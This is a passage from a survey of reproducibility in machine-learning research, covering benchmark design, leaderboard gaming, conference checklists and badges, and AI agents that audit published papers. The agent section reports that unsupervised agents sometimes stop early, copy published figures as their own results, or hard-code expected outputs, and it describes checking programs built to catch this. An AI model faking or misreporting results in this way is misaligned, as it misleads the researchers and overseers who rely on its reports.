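where x* is the lowest point of the original function f, o is a randomly chosen new location for it and M is a random rotation. At x = o, the new function g has the same value as f at x*. The random choices come from a fixed seed, so every algorithm faces the same functions.

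*COCO* builds such shifted instances into its test suites. Its main suite has 24 functions, each with six different numbers of variables and 15 instances of each, for a total of 2,160 problems. *Learning How to Optimize Black-Box Functions With Extreme Limits* (2021) draws on these problems. The lowest point is in a new place in each instance, and COCO measures an algorithm's runtime to each of a series of increasingly strict targets.

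Comparisons also have to count failed runs. COCO adds up the evaluations from all runs and divides the total by the number of successful ones. Suppose algorithm A reaches a target in ten of 15 runs, after 2,000 evaluations on average, and stops without reaching it after 10,000 in each of the other five. Its average runtime is (20,000 + 50,000)/10 = 7,000 evaluations. If algorithm B reaches the target after 5,000 evaluations in every run, it has the better average runtime, even though A's successful runs were faster on average.

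COCO also plots the share of function and target pairs that an algorithm has solved after a given number of evaluations. *Neural-BO* (2023) reports that its method did best on this measure, with a budget of 20 evaluations per variable. That is good evidence for problems that allow only a few evaluations, but it doesn't show which method would do best with a budget a thousand times larger.

Because COCO counts function evaluations instead of seconds, old results remain comparable with new ones. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) could use stored results for 129 algorithms from workshops going back to 2009 without running any of them. AlgoPerf measures time, so its organisers had to recalibrate the time limits when they moved to newer GPUs. However, COCO's count excludes the time an algorithm takes to choose each point.

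### Different tasks, different winners

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, showed that the ranking of methods can depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes. For example, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms in the first version of DomainBed, DANN came first on one dataset, CORAL on another, Mixup on a third and MMD on a fourth. CORAL had the highest average over all seven datasets, but Mixup would have had the highest without DomainNet, the largest dataset.

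A benchmark with fixed tasks at least stops authors from picking the dataset that suits them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found more than 20 public datasets in the recommender papers they studied, most of which were used in only one or two papers. But a shared benchmark commits a field to one selection of tasks, so authors should report the score on each task as well as the average.

Rankings depend on a benchmark's targets as well as its tasks. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made AlgoPerf's targets 12% easier, the better of two Muon entries, which had narrowly missed several of the original targets, rose from sixth place to first. Easing targets by the same percentage can also help more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, an NAdamW entry needed 5% of its original time on one task and 75% on another.

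### The same test images for years

Thousands of researchers have tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet images and kept the designs that scored best, so those designs might suit only those images. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking stayed largely the same, and the better classifiers led by slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. This is strong evidence that the progress was real, and accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

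The size of the test helps explain why reuse did so little harm. ImageNet scores usually come from 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points. The highest scorer among 200 equally good classifiers would gain about half a point by luck. On a test with 30 questions, the highest scorer among 200 models that each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly would gain about 25 points. The ImageNet result is weak evidence that reuse is harmless on small tests, or on language-model benchmarks whose questions may be in the training data.

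### Choosing what to submit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. The site's operators replied that every developer was free to test several versions, so a company that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also called the paper's simulation flawed, because the best of several versions may really be better than the others.

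When a company submits several versions of a model to a leaderboard and selects the top scorer, that version's lead isn't always luck. If the versions are identical, the lead will shrink as new votes come in. If they differ, the winner may well be the one voters like best. But then the company has used the site's voters to tune its model, which is another case of unequal tuning, because a rival that submitted one version has had no such help.

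The version of a model submitted to a benchmark may not be the one people can use. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena. The publicly released version later came 32nd.

### One mistake in many papers

When many people use the same code, they share its faults. The original AlgoPerf software gave entrants little control over batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network using running averages. Schedule-Free AdamW trains with one set of weights and is tested with another, so its running averages didn't match the weights under test, which badly hurt its accuracy on an image-recognition task. The organisers extended the software, and the corrected entry trained stably but still missed the target.

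Wen and colleagues found a subtler problem in the code behind Sophia, an optimiser that its inventors said was twice as fast as AdamW. The inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

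Shared data files can mislead in the same way. SpectralCF, one of the seven neural recommenders, came with a published training and test split. On that split, it found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method. But popular films were far more common in the test set than a random split would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films to everybody.

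People found these faults because the authors had shared their code or data. If every team had written its own code, there would have been more mistakes and less chance of finding them. A shared program also needs fixing only once, though the scores in older papers stay wrong.

### When nobody maintains the benchmark

Running a benchmark takes money and staff. An AlgoPerf entry that used all its time on all nine tasks would occupy four GPUs for about 111 hours. Google paid for the computing in the latest round, and if a sponsor loses interest, the rankings stop.

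Papers with Code was a free site that linked papers to their code and collected published scores into leaderboards for thousands of tasks. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. The data survived because its licence let others copy it, and volunteers have used the archive to build a successor, Papers With Code 2. But a leaderboard is useful only if people keep adding results. An outdated one can do harm, because authors who take their baseline from it may beat a method that others surpassed years ago.

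## Do checklists, badges and code requirements work?

Frameworks and benchmarks help readers only if authors use them and release the results, and most authors have little reason to spend time on this. Conferences and journals can give them a reason, because researchers need to publish. Since 2019, leading AI conferences and journals have introduced checklists, badges and rules about code. Authors now share far more than they did ten years ago, but there is little evidence that the checklists caused the increase.

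### What NeurIPS tried in 2019

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced at once. For accepted papers with a new algorithm, the organisers said they "expect (but not require)" code by the final version. They made all authors fill in a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper defines its error bars. They also invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers in a Reproducibility Challenge.

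About 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had supplied code when they submitted, and 74.4% of accepted papers had code in the final version. The year before, when NeurIPS only allowed code as supplementary material, the share of accepted papers with code in the final version was below 50%. Reviewers reported receiving code 5,298 times. They looked at it 2,255 times and found it useful 1,315 times.

The checklist had a more mixed reception, and 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but said error bars did not apply in 36%. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many authors must have thought error bars were irrelevant to their experiments. A checklist can make authors answer a question about uncertainty without making them rerun the experiment.

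Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were often more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful authors also write better papers. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the research. They find it encouraging that submissions rose by nearly 40%, but the field was growing quickly, so the increase shows only that the new rules didn't drive away most authors.

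### What a badge certifies

Some badges certify only that files are in an archive, while others certify that somebody else got the same results. The table compares the ACM's badges with those of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR). The ACM badges are taken from sysartifacts' *Badges* page for computer-systems conferences, and *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024) introduces the JAIR badges.

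| Badge | Requirement | Must another team get the results? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM: Artifacts Available | Artefacts are in a permanent public archive | No |
| ACM: Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Evaluators find them documented, complete and usable | No |
| ACM: Results Reproduced | Others get the main results, partly with the authors' artefacts | Yes |
| JAIR: Open data, Open source | All the data, or all the code, is in a lasting archive | No |
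| JAIR: Reproducible research | Both of these, and satisfactory checklist answers | No |
| JAIR: Independently reproduced | A third party publishes a successful reproduction | Yes |

OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages, gives the "Available" badge without evaluating the artefacts. The "Results Reproduced" badge is much more informative, but someone has to reproduce the results. cTuning warned in its instructions for reviewers at a 2023 computer-architecture conference that some papers might not be able to earn this badge because retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months.

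JAIR doesn't require code. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible*, the journal rejects papers without review if the authors leave its checklist incomplete, but they may answer "no" if they explain why. The journal also encourages abstracts with separate headings for objectives, methods and results.

Anyone may submit a report on an attempt to reproduce a JAIR paper. The original authors get four weeks to respond, and the journal links the report to their paper. If a later attempt fails, the paper can lose its "Independently reproduced" badge. The system is sensible but depends on volunteers. None of the journals surveyed in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* does its own code verification after publication.

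### Sixteen reproducibility papers

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at the ICLR conference in 2018, tries to recruit such volunteers. Many have been students doing a course project. In 2019, participants chose 173 of the roughly 1,400 papers accepted at NeurIPS. The organisers reviewed 84 of the resulting reports and published a small selection in the journal *ReScience*.

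Reproducing published results rarely leads to a new method or a record score, so the organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge have tried to make the work more prestigious. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of this year's Challenge, describes their efforts. In 2023 they moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a well-regarded journal, and in 2025 they held a separate conference at Princeton. In 2026 the Challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

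The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. Two examine the same method for making recommendations fairer, and another two examine the same work on interpreting neural networks. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its main track in 2025, so the Challenge can check only a tiny fraction of the literature. Even authors who submit to the Challenge don't have to release their code, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* only "strongly" recommends.

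### From 11% to 64% in ten years

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what authors share. It covers all 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer yes-or-no questions about what each paper documented, based on the paper's text. The model classed 52,328 papers (92%) as empirical.

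| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of seven items documented | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items documented | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The other five items are pseudocode, the data split, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental set-up. The team checked the model's answers by hand on 160 randomly chosen papers. The F1 score was above 90% for code and data. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The score was lowest for data splits and software versions, at about 81%. Those errors are too small to explain a rise from 11% to 64%.

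"Open code" means that the paper mentions a link to code, and nobody tested the links. "Open data" includes any well-known public dataset, so authors can meet this condition without sharing any data of their own.

Hicsonmez and colleagues did try the links, using a program to download each repository and a language model to inspect it. They found training or test code for about half of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. This suggests that many links don't lead to usable code, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 69% because they included theoretical papers and covered only three of the five conferences.

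They also report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, but their tables show smaller changes. The share of papers with code fell from 51% to 49% at NeurIPS. At the two computer vision conferences, it fell from 46% to 44% at CVPR and from 48% to 41% at ICCV since its previous meeting in 2023. It hardly changed at ICLR and ICML. Part of the fall at NeurIPS may come from the program, which failed to download 2,067 repositories in 2025, compared with 858 in 2024. The long rise seems to have stopped, but it's too early to call this a reversal.

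### How the 64% reproducibility rate was calculated

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't try to reproduce any of the papers. They took the success rates from the earlier attempt on 22 highly cited papers, 86% with code and data and 33% with data only, and applied them to every year:

2014: 0.86 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.57 = 0.28

2024: 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.64

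The 0.57 and 0.27 are the shares of papers with open data but no code. The 2024 result equals the share of papers with both open data and code by coincidence.

Because the two rates are fixed, the estimate changes only when the amount of sharing changes. It would still have risen if the average repository had become much worse since 2014. The rates also come from only seven and 15 papers. The 2024 figure is 35% if both rates are at the bottom of their 95% confidence intervals, and 78% if both are at the top. Counting only full successes in the earlier study (five of seven and one of 15) would give a rise from 12% to 48%.

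The result also depends on how papers without open data are counted. Coakley and colleagues say they exclude these papers because their reproducibility is unknown, but the formula keeps them in the total and so counts them as failures. Removing them from the total would give a rise from 42% to 70%. All these versions go up because authors share more, but none of them measures how many papers from 2024 another team could reproduce.

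### Did the checklists cause the change?

Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after. If the checklists had worked, they reasoned, growth should have sped up. These are the results for NeurIPS, in percentage points per year:

| Item | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Open data | 2.77 | 1.60 |
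| Data split | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 |
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Experimental set-up | −0.80 | 3.06 |

The share of papers with open code was already growing by five percentage points a year before the checklist, and it continued at almost the same rate afterwards, while hardware reporting rose sharply. This difference makes sense, because naming a GPU takes one sentence, whereas preparing code for strangers can take days. Across all five conferences, growth sped up in 15 of 35 cases, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. The team concludes there is no evidence that checklists accelerated the improvement.

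That conclusion is fair, but the test could easily have missed an effect. If a new rule raised code sharing by 20 points in its first year and growth then continued at the old rate, the trend lines before and after the rule would have the same slope. Something like this may have happened in 2019. Across the five conferences, open code rose by 56 points in ten years. The fitted trends account for about 17 points up to 2018 and 29 from 2019 on, which leaves roughly 10 for the step from 2018 to 2019, about twice the usual yearly growth. This is a rough calculation, because the trend lines don't pass exactly through the yearly figures, but it fits the jump that Pineau and colleagues saw at NeurIPS. If the jump was real, the code policies that NeurIPS and ICML adopted that year are a more likely cause than the checklist.

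Growth also has to slow when a figure approaches 100%, as the open data figure has. At ICML, the "after" trend is based on only two years, and some of the "before" years may have had a checklist too. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's checklist to 2023, but Pineau and colleagues mention one there in 2020. ICLR never had a checklist, only an optional statement.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened without the checklists, and better data wouldn't change that. Sharing might have slowed without them, in which case a steady trend would be a success. Many researchers submit to several of these conferences, so a habit learned at NeurIPS can spread to the others and make them a poor comparison group. Authors who dislike the rules can also submit elsewhere.

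A conference could test whether its checklist works by giving it to a random half of its authors. NeurIPS ran a similar trial in 2014, when it sent 10% of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they agreed.

### Requiring the code

The simplest proposal is to make sharing code a condition of publication, as the database conference VLDB does. Coakley and colleagues want a slightly weaker rule, under which authors share code by default and must explain why if they can't. They see the most room for improvement in the 27% of papers that use open data but don't share code. By their formula, the reproducibility rate would rise from 64% to 78% if all of these papers shared their code.

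That is probably too optimistic, because the 86% comes from authors who chose to release their code. Authors who are forced to release it may upload only the minimum. Somebody would have to check the uploads, and most reviewers are unpaid and short of time. The security conference ASIACCS asks for code unless authors have a valid reason to withhold it, but in 2026 it had no process for evaluating that code.

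A requirement also leaves the underlying incentives in place. Semmelrock and colleagues blame the pressure to publish quickly, which leaves researchers little time to tidy their code. Keeping code private can also give them a head start on the next paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that papers with public code get more than twice as many citations on average, but this may be because stronger teams share their code more often.

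Some authors can't release everything, because medical or financial data may be confidential or a company may own the software. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with private data also test their method on a public dataset. At NeurIPS in 2019, most authors from industry supplied no code at submission but did so by the final version. Coakley and colleagues find that papers with at least one industry author have documented slightly more than purely academic ones since 2018. But companies may have stopped publishing work they want to protect, which can't be measured by studying published papers.

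Hicsonmez and colleagues have little sympathy for companies that withhold code to slow down competitors. They argue that secrecy gains a company only a little time if the paper explains the method well enough for others to rebuild it, and that a paper without such an explanation has little scientific value. This is a good argument against secrecy as a default, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge a paper from a company that still won't release its code.

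### Checking what authors can show

For such cases, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose checking the evidence behind the scores instead. Authors would submit their training logs, their model's predictions and the program that scores those predictions. A reviewer would run the program and compare the result with the scores in the paper, and the conference would publish a rating for each paper. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data is private.

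This would catch copying errors and some of the scoring differences that made recommender libraries and translation papers so hard to compare. It is also fairly quick. In a small test with five experienced reviewers, a short scoring script took about five minutes to check and a long one took 45 minutes to an hour. The team recommends starting with the logs and adding the second check later.

But the reviewer would see only the last step of the experiment. Authors could forge the predictions, and a model trained on the test images would pass with an excellent score. Outsiders still couldn't build on the method. A published rating might mislead readers who take "consistent" to mean "correct", although Hicsonmez and colleagues say clearly that it doesn't. They also considered a secure server that would run companies' code without revealing it, but they think it would cost too much to be feasible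 soon.

### Rewarding people who find mistakes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that more effort should go into correcting papers after publication. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and finding a deep flaw often takes longer. When someone finds one, the big conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to the paper. One researcher who found a badly tuned baseline in a paper on a new optimiser posted the problem on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value the publication.

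The proposed track would also cover papers whose results repeat perfectly. Several well-known studies predicted that language models would soon deteriorate as they learned from text written by earlier models. Critics showed that this prediction depended on the unrealistic assumption that each new model would learn only from the previous one's output. With real text mixed in, most of the deterioration disappeared.

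One objection to a separate track for critiques is that conferences already publish good ones. Agarwal and colleagues' study of unreliable scores on Atari games, for example, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't know, and sometimes have ties to the people being criticised. Another objection is that the track would attract petty, hostile or mistaken submissions. As an example of a mistaken critique, Schaeffer and colleagues cite a team that refuted a defence against manipulated images and later found errors in its own experiments. They would therefore let the original authors take part in the review.

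The track would do less for ordinary papers, because reviewers would favour critiques of influential work. It would also help little when code is secret, because critics can test a company's claim only if the paper is specific enough. One of the proposal's examples is a privacy method whose inventors never defined "private".

To show what they had in mind, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. ICLR had selected the min-p paper for a talk in 2025. The critique is now one of the 16 papers in the NeurIPS reproducibility track and won an Outstanding Paper Award there, so the Challenge already provides some of the recognition they wanted. But the critique appears in TMLR, and the call for papers doesn't provide for linking critiques to the original papers, so people who find the ICLR paper may never learn about the critique.

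## Can AI agents check published results?

Conferences can't find enough volunteers to reproduce the papers they accept, so in 2026 several groups gave the work to AI agents, which got through thousands of papers in a few months. The agents are good at finding code that is missing or differs from the paper, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a result holds up.

### From a list of claims to a verdict

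An agent starts by listing the paper's claims. In the hypothetical paper, the claims might be that method A labels 91.2% of the images correctly, that method B labels 90.7%, and that A is therefore better. The agent then downloads the authors' code, or writes its own program if there is none. It runs the experiment, compares the new results with the published ones, and records its evidence and a verdict for each claim.

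Agents tend to take shortcuts when nobody supervises them. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports that an agent working from a prompt alone often stops partway or submits a figure copied from the paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions a social-science benchmark where agents sometimes returned the published numbers because missing files kept them from calculating new ones.

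Hans and Bilionis therefore make the agent keep its records in files that a separate program checks. Before comparing anything, the agent writes down where each claim appears and how it will judge a match. It works on one claim at a time and saves every command and output, including those from failed runs. The checking program rejects a match if no successful run produced it, or if the output file is identical to a figure in the paper. The agent can't declare the job finished until every claim on its list has accepted evidence.

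### PaperBench and what came after

OpenAI's PaperBench, the early benchmark for this kind of work, tested in 2025 whether agents could replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch. It graded them on more than 8,000 small tasks, which OpenAI had drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21% and human PhDs scored 41.4%, according to a forum post by cqsyf. The PhDs attempted only some of the papers, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

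Agents have improved a great deal since then. Hans and Bilionis had GPT-5.4 replicate four papers on machine learning for physics and engineering, three times each, without the original code. All 12 runs finished, in 1.2 to 13 hours, and the agent matched all 158 claims it had listed. This isn't equivalent to scoring 100% on PaperBench, because the agent chose which claims to test and set the rules for judging them.

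Newer tests also grade how an agent works. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to recreate one figure from a paper without seeing the original. The researchers trained a small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its programmer. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 alone on 60% of test tasks from fields it hadn't trained on. It was also more likely than those models to build the mechanism the paper describes instead of writing the expected output into the program. Programming skill is evidently not the only limit on these agents.

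### Reading the code of 100 papers

Agents in the cheapest audits mostly read code and run very little of it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used one such tool, AuditOwl, on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. An agent compares each paper's claims with the code, and a second pass tries to refute the agent's findings.

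AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in those 87, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. AuditOwl located the code behind every traced result in only 8% of the papers.

Eleven machine-learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) to be wrong, and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong findings is about 0.5% to 6%, or slightly wider because findings from the same paper are related. This is a very good record for an automatic reviewer, but it covers only false alarms. To learn how many faults AuditOwl misses, someone would have to plant known errors in working code and count how many it finds.

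Other audits contain cruder mistakes. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* calls it a critical fault that a project's settings name the models "gpt-5" and "o3", claiming that neither existed as of January 2025. Both are real OpenAI models. The auditor was probably a language model whose training data ended before their release.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

Hugging Face ran a much larger audit as a public competition with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants picked a paper from ICML 2026, had their own coding agent work on it and published a logbook of the results. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), an automated judge gave the verdicts, and people reviewed the winners' logbooks.

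Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. These are the outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% (242) |

The categories overlap. The 49% of papers without a verified claim aren't necessarily wrong, because missing artefacts and small tests left many claims undecided. Some of the falsifications exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that trained its model for a different goal from the one the paper stated. Authors confirmed several such findings and began correcting their papers.

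The competition mixed two kinds of check. Agents used the authors' code where they could, which tests reproducibility. If there was no code, they had to write their own under the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which tests replicability. They could replace a commercial language model with a similar open one if the commercial model wasn't the paper's own contribution. A claim that failed after such a swap might still hold for the original model.

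Many tests were also small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU time to each of the first 750 people who asked. One logbook, by JIghomena, covers a paper about PipeSD, a system that runs language models more efficiently by sharing the work between a cloud server and a local device. The agent instead gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved seven. That result can't show whether PipeSD works. The logbook correctly labels the test "toy-scale", but under the competition's rules that label still earned a point per claim.

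Each verified or falsified claim earned two points, which rewarded speed. The two leaders published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, together a tenth of the total. Nobody could have read that many papers closely in that time, so probably only the agent and the automated judge examined the evidence for most of these logbooks.

### What counts as a failure in the SAI review

In July 2026, SAI, an American company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. Its agent downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with each claim.

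*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news story, reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agent confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a second Chinese story, also gives the counts of 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five claims to check. The choice of total makes little difference, since eight papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92.

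How 程 turns the counts into failures matters much more. The story describes 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, but these are all the papers where the agent confirmed 40% of the claims or fewer. A paper with ten claims would be among the 58 even if the agent confirmed four and never tried the other six.

Unfinished experiments lower the scores a lot. The median paper had 28 to 30% of its claims confirmed, depending on the minimum number of claims a paper needed to be included. When SAI excluded experiments that the agent hadn't run, had stopped early or didn't have the hardware for, the median rose to between 42 and 50%. This is the better figure to quote, though it is still low for some of the most highly rated papers in the field.

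The remaining failures had familiar causes, such as missing files, broken dependencies and results that didn't match. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn. SAI also found faults that are hard to excuse. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper contained a table of scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code.

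### $20 or $8,900

SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. These figures imply that rerunning all 105 would cost at least $4 million, or about $39,000 per paper on average. These costs are for computing, so better agents won't reduce them much.

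The $20 that participants in the ICML competition received would pay for about 0.2% of the median rerun. An agent on that budget has to use fewer examples, a smaller model or a shorter training run. This can work well for checking claims that a program contains no bug or that a large effect exists, but it works badly for small differences. Detecting that A beats B by half a point could take 63 runs of each method, and an agent that trains each once on a tenth of the data will learn almost nothing about that difference. Some effects also appear only in long experiments. Abid describes counterexamples that emerged too late for short tests to catch.

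Dong and colleagues measured how often a failed run points to a real problem. They used an AI agent to audit 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the conference STAI-X 2026, with a limit of 30 minutes for each table or figure. The agent failed to produce fresh results for 85 of them, but judged that 68 of those 85 required nothing from the authors. Typically the experiment was too long for the time limit, or the authors had already explained that they couldn't share the data. Three of the 48 successful runs needed a correction because their output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Counting every failed run as "not reproducible" would give a failure rate of 64%, but the agent found a problem to raise with only 15% of the results.

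### When two checks of the same paper disagree

Agents can reach different verdicts on a paper because they divide it into different claims. The table shows the results when Hans and Bilionis gave the same agent each paper three times. The last column gives the number of claims for which the agent chose the same type of test in all three runs, such as a numerical comparison or a check of the overall pattern.

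| Paper | Claims listed in each run | Same type of test in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| PIFT (modelling physical systems with uncertainty) | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| PINN-I (solving equations with neural networks) | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
| PINN-II (discovering equations with neural networks) | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |
| SINDy (discovering simple equations from data) | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |

One run on PIFT listed 25 claims because it counted the panels of a composite figure separately. If an agent failed on a figure with ten panels, it might report one failure out of eight or ten out of 25, depending on how it counted the panels. A paper can therefore cross SAI's thresholds of 40 and 80% without any change in the evidence.

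The agent's own criteria for a match were sometimes lenient. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers, 37 of 39 numerical results passed. The agent had marked the other two as matched, but one had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

Two agents can test different things even when a claim is worded identically. In a discussion under a post by ProCreations, who came second in the ICML competition, a commenter counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a quantity α that could be as large as 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 and found that the statement failed. Another participant's agent found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence.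 If the calculation at 2/3 is right, the statement is false, even if it holds for smaller values.

The automated judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks because each verdict fitted the evidence presented with it. A "verified" label in this competition therefore means that the logbook is consistent, not that the paper is right. Conflicts probably affect more than the 11% of papers in which they were found, because they can be detected only when at least two teams test the same claim.

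A better judge would look for evidence that the agent left out. The judge that Falck and colleagues use can rerun the agent's code and see the original figure. They compared its assessments with 117 rankings by 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one, and report that the two agree. But each judgement takes ten minutes and requires its own computing resources.

Falsifications need the most care, since a wrong one can damage someone's reputation. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML competition withdrew one after finding that the agent had compared running times in different units. Dong and colleagues also ran their own audit three times on ten papers, and the agent asked for author action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 tables and figures. Those totals are fairly close, but they don't show whether the agent picked the same items each time.

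### 4,452 economics packages

Agents can work through thousands of papers when authors have to deposit a replication package of data and code, as several leading economics journals have required for years. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, downloaded every available package from five top journals and had a language model work through all 4,452, more than 40 times as many as SAI completed. Many economic analyses also need much less computation than training a large neural network.

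The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%), but a flagged article isn't necessarily wrong. If an article contains 150 numbers and each has a 1% chance of differing from the rerun, perhaps because of a typing error, the chance of at least one discrepancy is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, which is also 78%. The same caution applies to the other headline figure in 程's story, that a checker based on GPT-5 found errors in 99.2% of AI papers. More than half of those errors concerned mathematics and formulas, and 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers had a mistake that might affect how to read the results.

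With a package, an agent can also do more than rerun the analysis. Schwartz and colleagues tested how 1,908 articles responded to the removal of a small amount of data. In 963 of them, leaving out a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This count may overstate how fragile the articles are, because an estimate close to zero can easily double, and one such estimate is enough for an article to be counted. The result is still a useful warning that an exact rerun could not give. The workflow also made a calculation more than ten times as fast in 496 articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, so the team had some reason to present the models favourably.

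Standard deposits make failures much easier to interpret, though they don't guarantee that results match. If an agent can't reproduce an ICML paper, the code may be missing. In economics, the agent at least starts with a package that the authors prepared for reproduction. All 4,452 articles have a deposited package, so the study can't show how well the deposit requirement works.

### What lists and logbooks add

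Authors could remove much of the disagreement by listing their own claims. At STAI-X, authors filled in a row for every table and figure, giving the command that produces it, the expected running time, how close a new result should be to the published one, and whether outsiders could reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. With such a list, an agent checks the same claims each time, rather than finding eight in a paper one day and 25 the next, and it doesn't have to set its own pass mark.

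To test the effect of the forms, Dong and colleagues repeated their three audits of the ten papers with the forms left blank. The agent asked for author action in 72% of its assessments, up from 58% with completed forms. Some of the extra requests probably came from misunderstandings that the authors' answers would have prevented. But completed forms could also lead the agent to miss problems. One form contained instructions to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that received it did only that. An agent with a blank form went back to the original data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. Auditors should therefore treat the authors' list as the minimum to check and let the agent look further.

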